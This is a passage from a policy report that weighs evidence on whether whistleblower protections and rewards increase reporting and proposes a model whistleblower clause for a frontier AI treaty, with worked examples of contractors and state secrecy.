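The laws and draft clauses described so far rest on the prediction that protected employees will be more likely to report violations. LawAI argues that employees often see wrongdoing well before the government does, that fear of retaliation can keep them quiet, and that banning retaliation is an efficient way to bring them forward. No frontier AI treaty exists on which to test this, so the evidence comes mostly from fraud, workplace safety and the US civil service. It supports the first two claims much better than the third.

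### How fraud comes out

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because in other industries they uncover 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. These figures closely match those in the 2016 edition of a survey in which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, asks its members about cases they have investigated. In the 2024 edition, which covered 1,921 cases, tips uncovered 43 percent and internal audits 14 percent.

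Employees sent 52 percent of those tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources, so employees' tips uncovered about 22 percent of the frauds. The survey covers only detected fraud and doesn't test whether legal protection led anyone to speak. It is good evidence that insiders are a leading source of information, but it provides very little evidence about whistleblower laws.

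Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found a similar share using a different method, tracing who had first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17 percent, more than the SEC or the auditors. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

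### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The study closest to the subject is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). It covers 30 people drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020, in 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to answer 58 questions.

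Beri and Baker gave a range when the sources did not settle a question. Seventeen of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate was 57 to 67 percent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 | Likely effect of choosing famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Too high, since punishment makes a better story |
| Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting | 43–83% | Leaves out everyone whom fear silenced |
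| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% | Perhaps too high, since the lists favour admired people |
| Sought anonymity | 13% | Much too low, since hidden people rarely become famous |

The second row is the easiest to misread. Suppose that 100 employees each learn of a violation and 80 of them are afraid to report it. Eight of the 80 report it anyway, as do ten of the other 20. Fear would then appear in 44 percent of the known cases, even though it affected 80 percent of the employees, including 72 of the 82 who stayed silent. A sample of people who reported cannot show how many more would report if the law protected them, which is the figure a treaty negotiator needs.

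Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but that information was too sparse to publish. They defend the finding on motives by citing an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers. Those whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though their lawsuits could pay them a share of any money recovered. At least a third of Beri and Baker's sample also had a grudge, so good and bad motives often went together. Ganz and Koch recommend protecting a disclosure whatever its motive, and these cases suggest that a stricter rule would give employers an argument against many honest reports.

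AIWI has documented 22 people from frontier AI and big technology companies who raised concerns. Sixteen of them, or 73 percent, were anonymous, compared with 13 percent in the famous cases. AIWI can count only the cases that became visible, and it found the anonymous ones through journalists, so its figure is no more representative than the 13 percent. The AIWI cases do suggest that AI staff are taking concerns to journalists anonymously, which neither SB 53 nor most other American laws protect.

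### Before and after protection

Surveys of U.S. federal employees offer a rare comparison of reporting before and after Congress strengthened their protection through the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these employees' appeals, conducted the surveys in 1983 and 1992. Among employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, the share who reported it rose from 30 to 50 percent. Among those who reported it, the share who suffered reprisals or threats also rose, from 24 to 37 percent.

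Protection may well have encouraged the additional reports, but the new law had not stopped the punishment. Much else changed in those nine years, and the reprisal figures depend on what the employees themselves regarded as reprisal. In a later report, the Board found that federal employees rated personal consequences as less important than whether the wrongdoing endangered lives and whether anyone would act on a report. People may describe themselves as braver than they are, but Beri and Baker also found that doubts about whether anyone would act were a deterrent in at least 40 percent of their cases. Ganz and Koch call these doubts the primary deterrent.

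A cleaner test uses unemployment insurance. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared workplaces in American states that raised unemployment benefits with workplaces in states that did not. Higher benefits make dismissal less painful without changing the employer's conduct. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator. This supports the idea behind protection, that people report more when they have less to lose.

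Unemployment benefits are small compared with pay at a frontier developer. California's maximum benefit has long been $450 a week, or $11,700 over six months. The median Anthropic engineer earns about that much in a week, according to the self-reported figures given earlier. Unemployment benefits would hardly affect her decision whether to report a violation, so protecting her would take compensation much closer to her actual loss.

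### How often whistleblowers win

A promise of compensation is worth little to an employee who expects to lose in court. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined the first three years of whistleblower decisions under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5 percent of those that went on to a judge.

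These claims failed even though Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same two-part burden of proof as SB 53, which favours employees. Many failed because of the gaps in coverage described earlier, before anyone considered the employer's motive. Moberly also found that investigators often did not hold employers to the statute's demanding standard of proof. Narrow definitions can prevent a good rule on proof from helping employees, which is a reason for a treaty clause to settle scope first.

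*Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?*, a 2021 study by the Government Accountability Project and the International Bar Association, examined retaliation cases around the world. Whistleblowers won roughly one in five of these cases, and many countries with whistleblower laws had no published decisions. The European and Japanese reforms described earlier were too recent to affect the results.

Neither study shows how often a deserving employee gets nothing. Employers tend to settle the strongest claims, which removes them from the count, and a law also works by deterring dismissals. But an engineer deciding whether to report sees mostly the published record. LawAI's claim that a ban on retaliation is an efficient incentive looks weak when so few employees who bring claims under it win.

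### Why a reward can do more

A ban on retaliation can at best return an employee to where she was. Take the engineer in the earlier example, who would lose about $1.1 million if her company dismissed her and she was out of work for two years. Suppose that she expects a 60 percent chance of dismissal and, if that happens, a 20 percent chance of winning full compensation. Her expected loss from reporting is

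$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times \$1.1 \text{ million} = \$528{,}000.$$

Better courts could bring this close to zero, but no court would make it positive. A reward could. If she had a 5 percent chance of receiving $15 million, it would add $750,000 to the other side. She would not have to prove why her company dismissed her, only that her information led to a penalty, and she could collect even if the company never learned her name. (These probabilities are illustrations, loosely based on the studies above.)

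Dyck and colleagues found a pattern that fits this reasoning. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually 15 to 30 percent. Healthcare companies are especially open to these suits because public insurance pays many of their bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so the gap may not be due entirely to money. The percentage of frauds exposed by employees did not rise after Sarbanes-Oxley introduced job protection in 2002, although the data ended two years later.

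Two later studies come closer to isolating the effect of rewards. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act suits easier or harder to win in different parts of the country. Where the rulings favoured whistleblowers, people filed more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee compared companies newly exposed to rewards by the SEC's programme with companies already exposed to them under state laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent. Some fraud goes undetected, so that estimate depends on how well the available measures capture it.

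The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions, but only when these exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, reporting a single violation of SB 53 would earn nothing, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even without the threshold, the reward could not exceed $300,000, well below the engineer's expected loss. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $150 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and a 10 percent reward would be the $15 million in the example. Beri and Baker recommend both high sanctions and a share above the SEC's range, since a researcher at a leading developer may be giving up an unusually lucrative career.

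They add that the reward must stay below the sanction. Otherwise a manager and an employee could arrange a violation, report it, pay the fine and divide the difference. They would also consider lower rewards for auditors and others whom a company already pays to find problems.

Their own 30 cases provide little evidence about rewards either way. At least eight of the whistleblowers had some financial motive, but only four used a legal process that could have paid them. The recommendation rests on economic theory and on a 2023 review of experiments, which found that rewards increase reporting. The review also found conflicting evidence on whether money drives out moral motives. That matters for AI because employees who report for a reward may lose the respect of their small professional circle. However, an engineer who would have reported out of conscience anyway can presumably decline the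 payment. American experience with ship crews is consistent with the fraud studies.

### False and trivial reports

Rewards and protection both attract bad reports as well as good ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. These figures overstate the share of bad tips, because awards come several years after tips and a useful tip may not lead to a sanction large enough for an award. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Still, critics quoted by Beri and Baker think the SEC's whistleblower office is badly understaffed, with 30 to 50 people to sort the tips.

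Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters much less than how many of them lead to punishment. If an authority often punished companies on false information, a company could expect fines even if it obeyed the rules, so it would have less reason to obey. A false tip that an official quickly discards has no such effect. Dey and colleagues' results are reassuring, since the government joined a larger share of suits when incentives were stronger, which would be odd if most of the additional suits had been worthless.

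A laboratory experiment suggests that protection can also encourage false reports. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider had participants play employers, employees and prosecutors. When the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe in a violation, employees reported more often, but some poor performers made false claims to protect their jobs. Prosecutors then became less willing to investigate. Protection that depended on facts avoided much of this. The evidence is limited because participants played for small sums without risking their careers, and because a bare claim of belief is a looser standard than reasonable belief. The experiment still shows why an authority's ability to check reports affects whether protection works.

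A treaty authority would probably receive fewer reports than the SEC, because few people work for frontier developers. An inspector can check a report about a training run against records. Reports about possible future dangers would take far longer to assess, and there may well be more of them.

### What AI company staff say

Few good surveys of AI company employees exist yet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared blacklisting and 40 percent said they feared losing equity.

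The 82 percent figure is weak evidence about whistleblowing because it would include an engineer who let an exaggerated accuracy claim pass in a meeting, and because "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. The reasons given are more useful, since they include lost equity and blacklisting, which are among the harms that existing laws handle worst.

According to Gantt, an anonymous 2024 survey of staff at leading developers found that many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic worried about their employers' approach to AI development. This does not show that they were afraid to report. Gantt argues that uncertainty about what the law protects will itself deter people from reporting, which is plausible when even lawyers disagree about who counts as a covered employee under SB 53.

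AIWI is running a survey with Coventry University that could fill the gap. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what might stop them from speaking up, which channels they know and how their companies evaluate concerns. Because the survey records no names or IP addresses, AIWI tries to screen out impostors through controlled recruitment and questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Respondents will be volunteers, who may be more worried or less frightened than their colleagues. No results appear to be public yet.

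Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) put similar questions to more than 1,000 Americans. One in three said fear of consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct, and over 40 percent did not know of government programmes offering confidentiality, protection and rewards. The law firm that commissioned the survey represents whistleblowers. Even so, ignorance of the programmes is inexpensive to fix, and Beri and Baker suggest compulsory training and an office that advises people before they report.

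### From fraud to AI

The fraud studies concern wrongdoing that has already happened and that an investigator can confirm, such as missing money or a false account. An undeclared training run is similar, since the developer's register is already wrong when the engineer reports it. The evidence should therefore apply fairly well to breaches of a treaty's declaration rules. It applies less well to a warning that a lawful model might one day help someone build a weapon. Nobody can confirm such a warning quickly, so the belief that no one will act may deter reporting more than it does in fraud cases. On the other hand, federal employees said that danger to lives moved them most, and people who fear a catastrophe may accept a personal loss that an accountant reporting fraud would not.

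A training run can also end much sooner than the wrongdoing whistleblowers usually report. Wrongdoing was continuing in 80 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, and where they could date its end, it had lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first told someone within a year, which is quick enough to stop a long fraud but too slow to stop a 74-day training run. Half first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. If AI company employees reported in the same way, a treaty's enforcers would often learn of a violation after the company had trained its model.

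The number of people who know about a violation also matters more in AI. If each of $n$ people reports independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one report is $1-(1-p)^n$. The table applies this formula to the 60 people who could read the training logs in the earlier example, and to the smaller groups of eight and two who knew more.

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 10% chance |
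|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% |
| 60 | 95% | 99.8% |

A law that doubled each person's willingness to report would make little difference where 60 people understood what was happening, because someone would almost certainly report it anyway. It would make the most difference in the middle row. If only two people understood, the violation would probably stay hidden even with the law.

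In practice, colleagues do not decide independently whether to report, and a company that deliberately breaks the rules can choose whom to tell. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes as one of six layers of verification. They describe the programmes as simple, precedented and nearly ready to use, but rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The secret weapons programmes described earlier employed many people for years, and very few of them spoke out.

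Secrecy would also slow a project whose purpose is speed. To confine knowledge of the split run to two people, the company would have to keep the other 58 away from logs they normally use, or falsify the logs. An engineer who suddenly loses access to her own records may wonder why.

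## How strongly the treaty should bind

A frontier AI treaty could leave out whistleblowers or include one of four clauses, each firmer than the last. No government appears to have taken a public position on such a clause. Arguments below that name no supporter are ones anyone could make.

| Option | What a state would have to do | Closest existing text | What an engineer punished for reporting could use |
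|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Nothing | Council of Europe AI convention | Whatever national law happens to exist |
| Duty to consider | Study the question | UN Convention against Corruption, Article 33 | The same |
| Duty to protect | Pass some protection, in a form it chooses | An article dropped from the Council of Europe AI convention | A national law that may not cover her |
| Detailed minimum standard | Pass a law with listed contents | EU Directive | A law whose main terms she can know in advance |
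| Minimum standard with direct access | Pass that law and protect reports to the treaty body | In part, the draft by Scher and colleagues | That law, and a route outside her own country |

### The case for each option

A treaty without a whistleblower clause would be shorter, and its negotiators would avoid a dispute about employment law. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause on informants, and its members still destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. A state with a good whistleblower law would keep it even if the treaty did not require one.

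The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention considered a whistleblower clause but did not keep it. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) has no article on whistleblowers. In the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December, Article 19 would have made each party "take appropriate measures to ensure protection of whistleblowers" in relation to AI activities that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The whole article was in square brackets, which in treaty drafts usually means that states have not agreed on it. The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted the following May, has no whistleblower article, and its Article 19 is about public consultation.

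The drafts don't record who proposed the article or who objected. The negotiators included the United States, Japan and Canada as well as European governments, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The legal scholar Stoyanova reviewed the negotiating documents in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and found that protection weakened during the talks. The change to the whistleblower article may therefore have been part of a general reduction in protection.

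It would have done little for employees of frontier developers in any case, because Article 3 of the final text lets each state choose between applying the convention's obligations to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention also excludes national defence.

A duty to consider protection would be the easiest clause to agree on, since the United States, China and Britain have all accepted one in the corruption convention. It would put the subject on the agenda of the treaty's review meetings, where members could later agree on firmer wording. The corruption convention gives little reason to expect them to do so, because its wording has not changed in more than twenty years.

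The treaty could require states to protect whistleblowers but let each state choose how, which would suit countries with different legal systems. Where employers can dismiss at will, staff need a ban on retaliation and a court that acts quickly. Elsewhere, a labour inspector who can reverse a dismissal within days might work better. Statutes vary even within the United States. Katyal distinguishes "core" statutes, written mainly to protect whistleblowers, from "adjunct" ones that add protection to a law on another subject. Some statutes only let a punished employee sue, while others also provide for a reward. EU governments would probably support this flexible option because they already have whistleblower laws and would have little to change.

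Supporters of a detailed minimum standard can point out that an engineer's protection often depends on details, such as whether she is a contractor or who must prove the employer's motive. A general duty leaves those details to legislatures that may overlook them. It is also hard to enforce, because another government can check whether a statute covers contractors but can argue for years about whether a measure is "appropriate".

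Sayidali and colleagues argue that good whistleblower law is tailored to its industry, though their audience is Congress, not treaty negotiators. The Legal 500 lists the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project among AWPA's endorsers, and both would probably support a treaty requirement too.

Direct access to the treaty body matters when the national authority is involved in the violation. Scher and colleagues propose both direct access and asylum in their draft treaty. Beri and Baker explain why an international whistleblower programme appeals to states. A government can gain by cheating while its rivals comply, and the programme makes cheating less attractive because other states are more likely to find out.

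### Three arguments for a binding duty

Protection costs governments very little compared with technical monitoring. Suppose that a national office to receive reports employs 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, or $10 million a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price the chips in a 5,000-chip data centre cost

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{\$500{,}000}{16} \approx \$156 \text{ million}.$$

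Baker and colleagues think that monitoring built into chips may require states to replace insecure ones. Replacing the chips at that one site would cost as much as running the office for more than 15 years, ignoring the old chips' resale value. Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and expect them to take less than a year to set up. The argument holds on cost, but a cheap programme may find very little.

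A more important argument is that protection supports almost every other duty in the treaty. Scher and colleagues list the violations an insider could report under their draft, including oversized training runs, hidden chip clusters, banned research, and new chips diverted from monitoring. Banned research is the hardest of these to detect by other means, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a much more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. An authority could realistically tell all of them how to report.

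Insiders also make technical checks harder to defeat. A state that wanted to cheat monitoring built into chips would need people to find a flaw, tamper with the hardware or alter the design at the factory. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval. Each person involved is another possible witness. This is the best reason for a firm clause, although it depends on at least one of them being willing to talk.

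The claim that states would otherwise attract companies by leaving staff unprotected is much weaker. Most leading American developers have stayed in California despite its broad whistleblower law. Engineers, electricity and chips probably matter far more to them. The danger would grow under a strict treaty, because a developer planning to violate it might prefer a country where staff had no protection. But a minimum standard would help only if that country joined the treaty.

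### Five objections

Governments are protective of their employment law, and in the United States, Congress and the states already disagree over who should regulate AI developers. But the clause would forbid only one reason for dismissal, and Congress has passed many such bans for particular industries. In 1920 the Supreme Court also upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds, which Congress had passed to carry out a treaty with Britain, although hunting had been a matter for the states.

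Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the effort to replace state AI safety laws with a federal standard, co-sponsored AWPA, so opposing state rules does not mean opposing protection for staff. Companies might even welcome similar rules everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues consider harmonisation across jurisdictions critical to reducing developers' compliance burden. The objection therefore fails against a narrow clause, but it would succeed against one that required a valid reason for any dismissal.

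Strongly binding terms may also lead fewer countries to ratify. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, which is 67 if all 100 senators take part. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, so at least 11 Republicans would have to agree. Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate, so only four Republicans would be needed. The same statute could also protect people who report breaches of the agreement.

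The loss can be compared with the gain. Suppose that an important state would join with probability $p$ if the clause were weak, and that a firm clause lowers this by $d$ but raises the treaty's value by a fraction $c$. The firm clause is worth having if

$$(1+c)(p-d) > p, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{d}{p-d}.$$

If the state had an even chance of joining and the clause lowered that chance by 5 percentage points, the clause would be worth including only if it made the treaty at least 11 percent more valuable. If it lowered the chance by 20 points, the required gain would be 67 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but they probably differ sharply between the two firmest options. A minimum standard would require the United States to adopt rules that members of both parties already support for AI workers, while direct access would require it to let its citizens report American secrets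 to an organisation in which China has a large say.

The objection is therefore much stronger against direct access. Negotiators could put direct access in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that members can choose to join. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has one that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. The United States, China and Britain have not joined it, so a similar protocol on AI might well miss the countries that matter most. If states accepted limits as strict as those Scher and colleagues propose, with foreign inspectors in their data centres, direct access would be a small further step and should go in the main text.

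An American security official might object that open societies would reveal more than closed ones. Suppose eight people know of a violation, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it in an open country but a 1 percent chance in a closed one. By the earlier formula, the violation would come to light 57 percent of the time in the open country and 8 percent of the time in the closed one.

This barely weakens the case for a national minimum standard. Reports would go to the country's own authority, so the American government would learn what American companies were hiding from it, which it should want to know. If reports went straight to the treaty body, the open country would expose itself more often, and its rivals would benefit. The regular staff meetings that Baker and colleagues propose would narrow the gap by giving staff in the closed country a safer way to talk, but would not remove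 it.

Companies may respond to whistleblower protections by writing less down. If a frank memo about a model's dangers could support a whistleblower's claim two years later, a cautious lawyer might advise staff to discuss such things by phone. No study has measured this effect at AI companies, and it would vary by type of record. A developer cannot train a large model without logs, and a treaty would probably require it to keep them. Opinions about risk are easier to leave out, so the objection holds for those. A duty to record safety tests and decisions to release a model would limit the loss of records, and a company that kept important decisions off paper would make the employees who were present more valuable as witnesses.

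Technical checks might work better than staff reports in the long run. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they studied. Until researchers have made those features hard to cheat, states would still need staff reports.

Automation could later weaken the case for relying on staff to report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. If AI systems did most of the engineering and only ten people understood a project, each with a 5 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 40 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A person could remove that training, but would then be another potential witness.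 Negotiators should plan to review the clause every few years, since the number of human witnesses may change quickly.

### A model clause

Despite the objections, there is a good case for a detailed minimum standard on the few points that most often determine whether a person is protected. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any negotiation.

> **Protection of people who report (illustration)**
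>
> 1. Each Party shall protect by law any person who reports, on reasonable grounds, (a) an activity that this treaty requires Parties to prohibit, limit or declare, even if national law does not yet do so; (b) an attempt to conceal such an activity; or (c) a danger on the list that the Parties keep for this article.
> 2. This protection covers anyone who learned of the matter through past or present work, paid or unpaid, for a developer, its suppliers, an organisation that tests its systems, or the state.
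> 3. Any contract or policy term that would prevent, punish or discourage such a report has no effect.
> 4. Each Party shall name an authority with the power to demand records and the clearance to see secret ones, and shall notify the treaty body. Anyone may report to this authority without first telling the employer.
> 5. If a person shows that she reported and then suffered harm in her work, whoever caused the harm must prove by clear and convincing evidence that they would have done the same without the report.
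> 6. Each Party shall choose its own courts, procedures, remedies, penalties and rewards. It may give more protection than this article requires, but may not use the article to justify reducing existing protection. Employers may still dismiss people for any other lawful reason or for none.
> 7. Within two years of joining, and regularly afterwards, each Party shall publish the number, outcome and duration of claims under this article.

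The two-year deadline in paragraph 7 follows the Council of Europe's AI convention, which also lets its members give wider protection than it requires.

| Point | Fixed for every state | Left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Treaty violations, concealment and listed dangers | Whether to protect reports of other dangers |
| Persons | Anyone who learned of the matter through work | Relatives, helpers and job applicants |
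| Contracts | Terms that block reports are void | Fines for using them, and notices to staff |
| Authority | A named office with access to records and secrets | Which office, its size and its deadlines |
| Burden of proof | The employer must disprove retaliation to a high standard | Which court decides, how fast, and what it can order |
| Remedies | Nothing | Compensation, reinstatement, fines and rewards |

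The list of dangers is a compromise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident, instead of requiring a "substantial and specific danger". That test suits AI better because experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, but employers would struggle to predict which reports it covered. A list is more predictable and easier to agree on. Its first entry might be a model that gives working instructions for a biological weapon. However, a list can be slow to update. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to their lists only 27 years after Mirzayanov's warning. Any state could adopt the broader test for itself under paragraph 6.

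Paragraph 2 mentions the state because governments may build advanced AI themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. It finds that existing American law may not clearly protect the project's staff.

Leaving remedies to states is the largest concession. A government could comply with the clause while capping compensation at three months' pay, which would do little for an engineer who had lost a million dollars in shares. But awards differ so much between countries that a fixed level could hold up the negotiations for years. Negotiators could add the size of awards to the figures in paragraph 7, so that other members would at least know which countries pay almost nothing.

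### The clause in two countries

The freelance tester in California found that one model's training had been split into two runs. She told the regulator, and the company ended her contract. She would probably lose under SB 53 because she was not an employee. Suppose the United States has joined the treaty and Congress has written the clause into federal law.

Paragraph 1 covers her report because the model's total counts under the treaty, paragraph 2 covers her as a contractor, and paragraph 3 stops the company from using her NDA against her. She shows the court her report and the message ending her contract. The company must then prove it is highly probable that it would have dropped her anyway, which would be hard without a record from before her report. Congress would still decide how much she received.

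If the United States had joined the treaty but Congress had passed no law to carry it out, she would probably have no claim and could only hope that another member complained on her behalf. She would also have difficulty if the government had approved the split and classified it. The named authority could read her evidence, but the government could ask the court to exclude it under the state secrets privilege, an American rule that has ended whole lawsuits.

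Now suppose she works in a country like China, where judges answer to the ruling party, and the country's parliament has copied the clause word for word.

| | Independent courts | Courts that answer to the government |
|---|---|---|
| The company hid the run from the government | The authority acts, and she probably wins her claim | The authority probably acts, and she may win if officials favour her |
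| The government approved the run | She can sue, but secrecy may defeat her claim | The authority buries the report, and she may go to prison |

If the company had deceived the government, the whistleblower clause could still work fairly well, because officials would want the information. Other treaty members would benefit too, since a violation that worried them would probably end.

If the government had approved the run, the clause would achieve very little. Other members could point to a specific broken promise, but that would not help the tester in time.

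The clause could even harm an engineer in a country that does not honor its whistleblower law. She might trust the law, report to the named authority under her own name, and be in custody within a week. Other governments should therefore not treat such a country's law as evidence of compliance with the treaty or encourage its engineers to rely on it. They would need inspections and technical checks there, and direct access for engineers to the treaty body if the country would agree to it.
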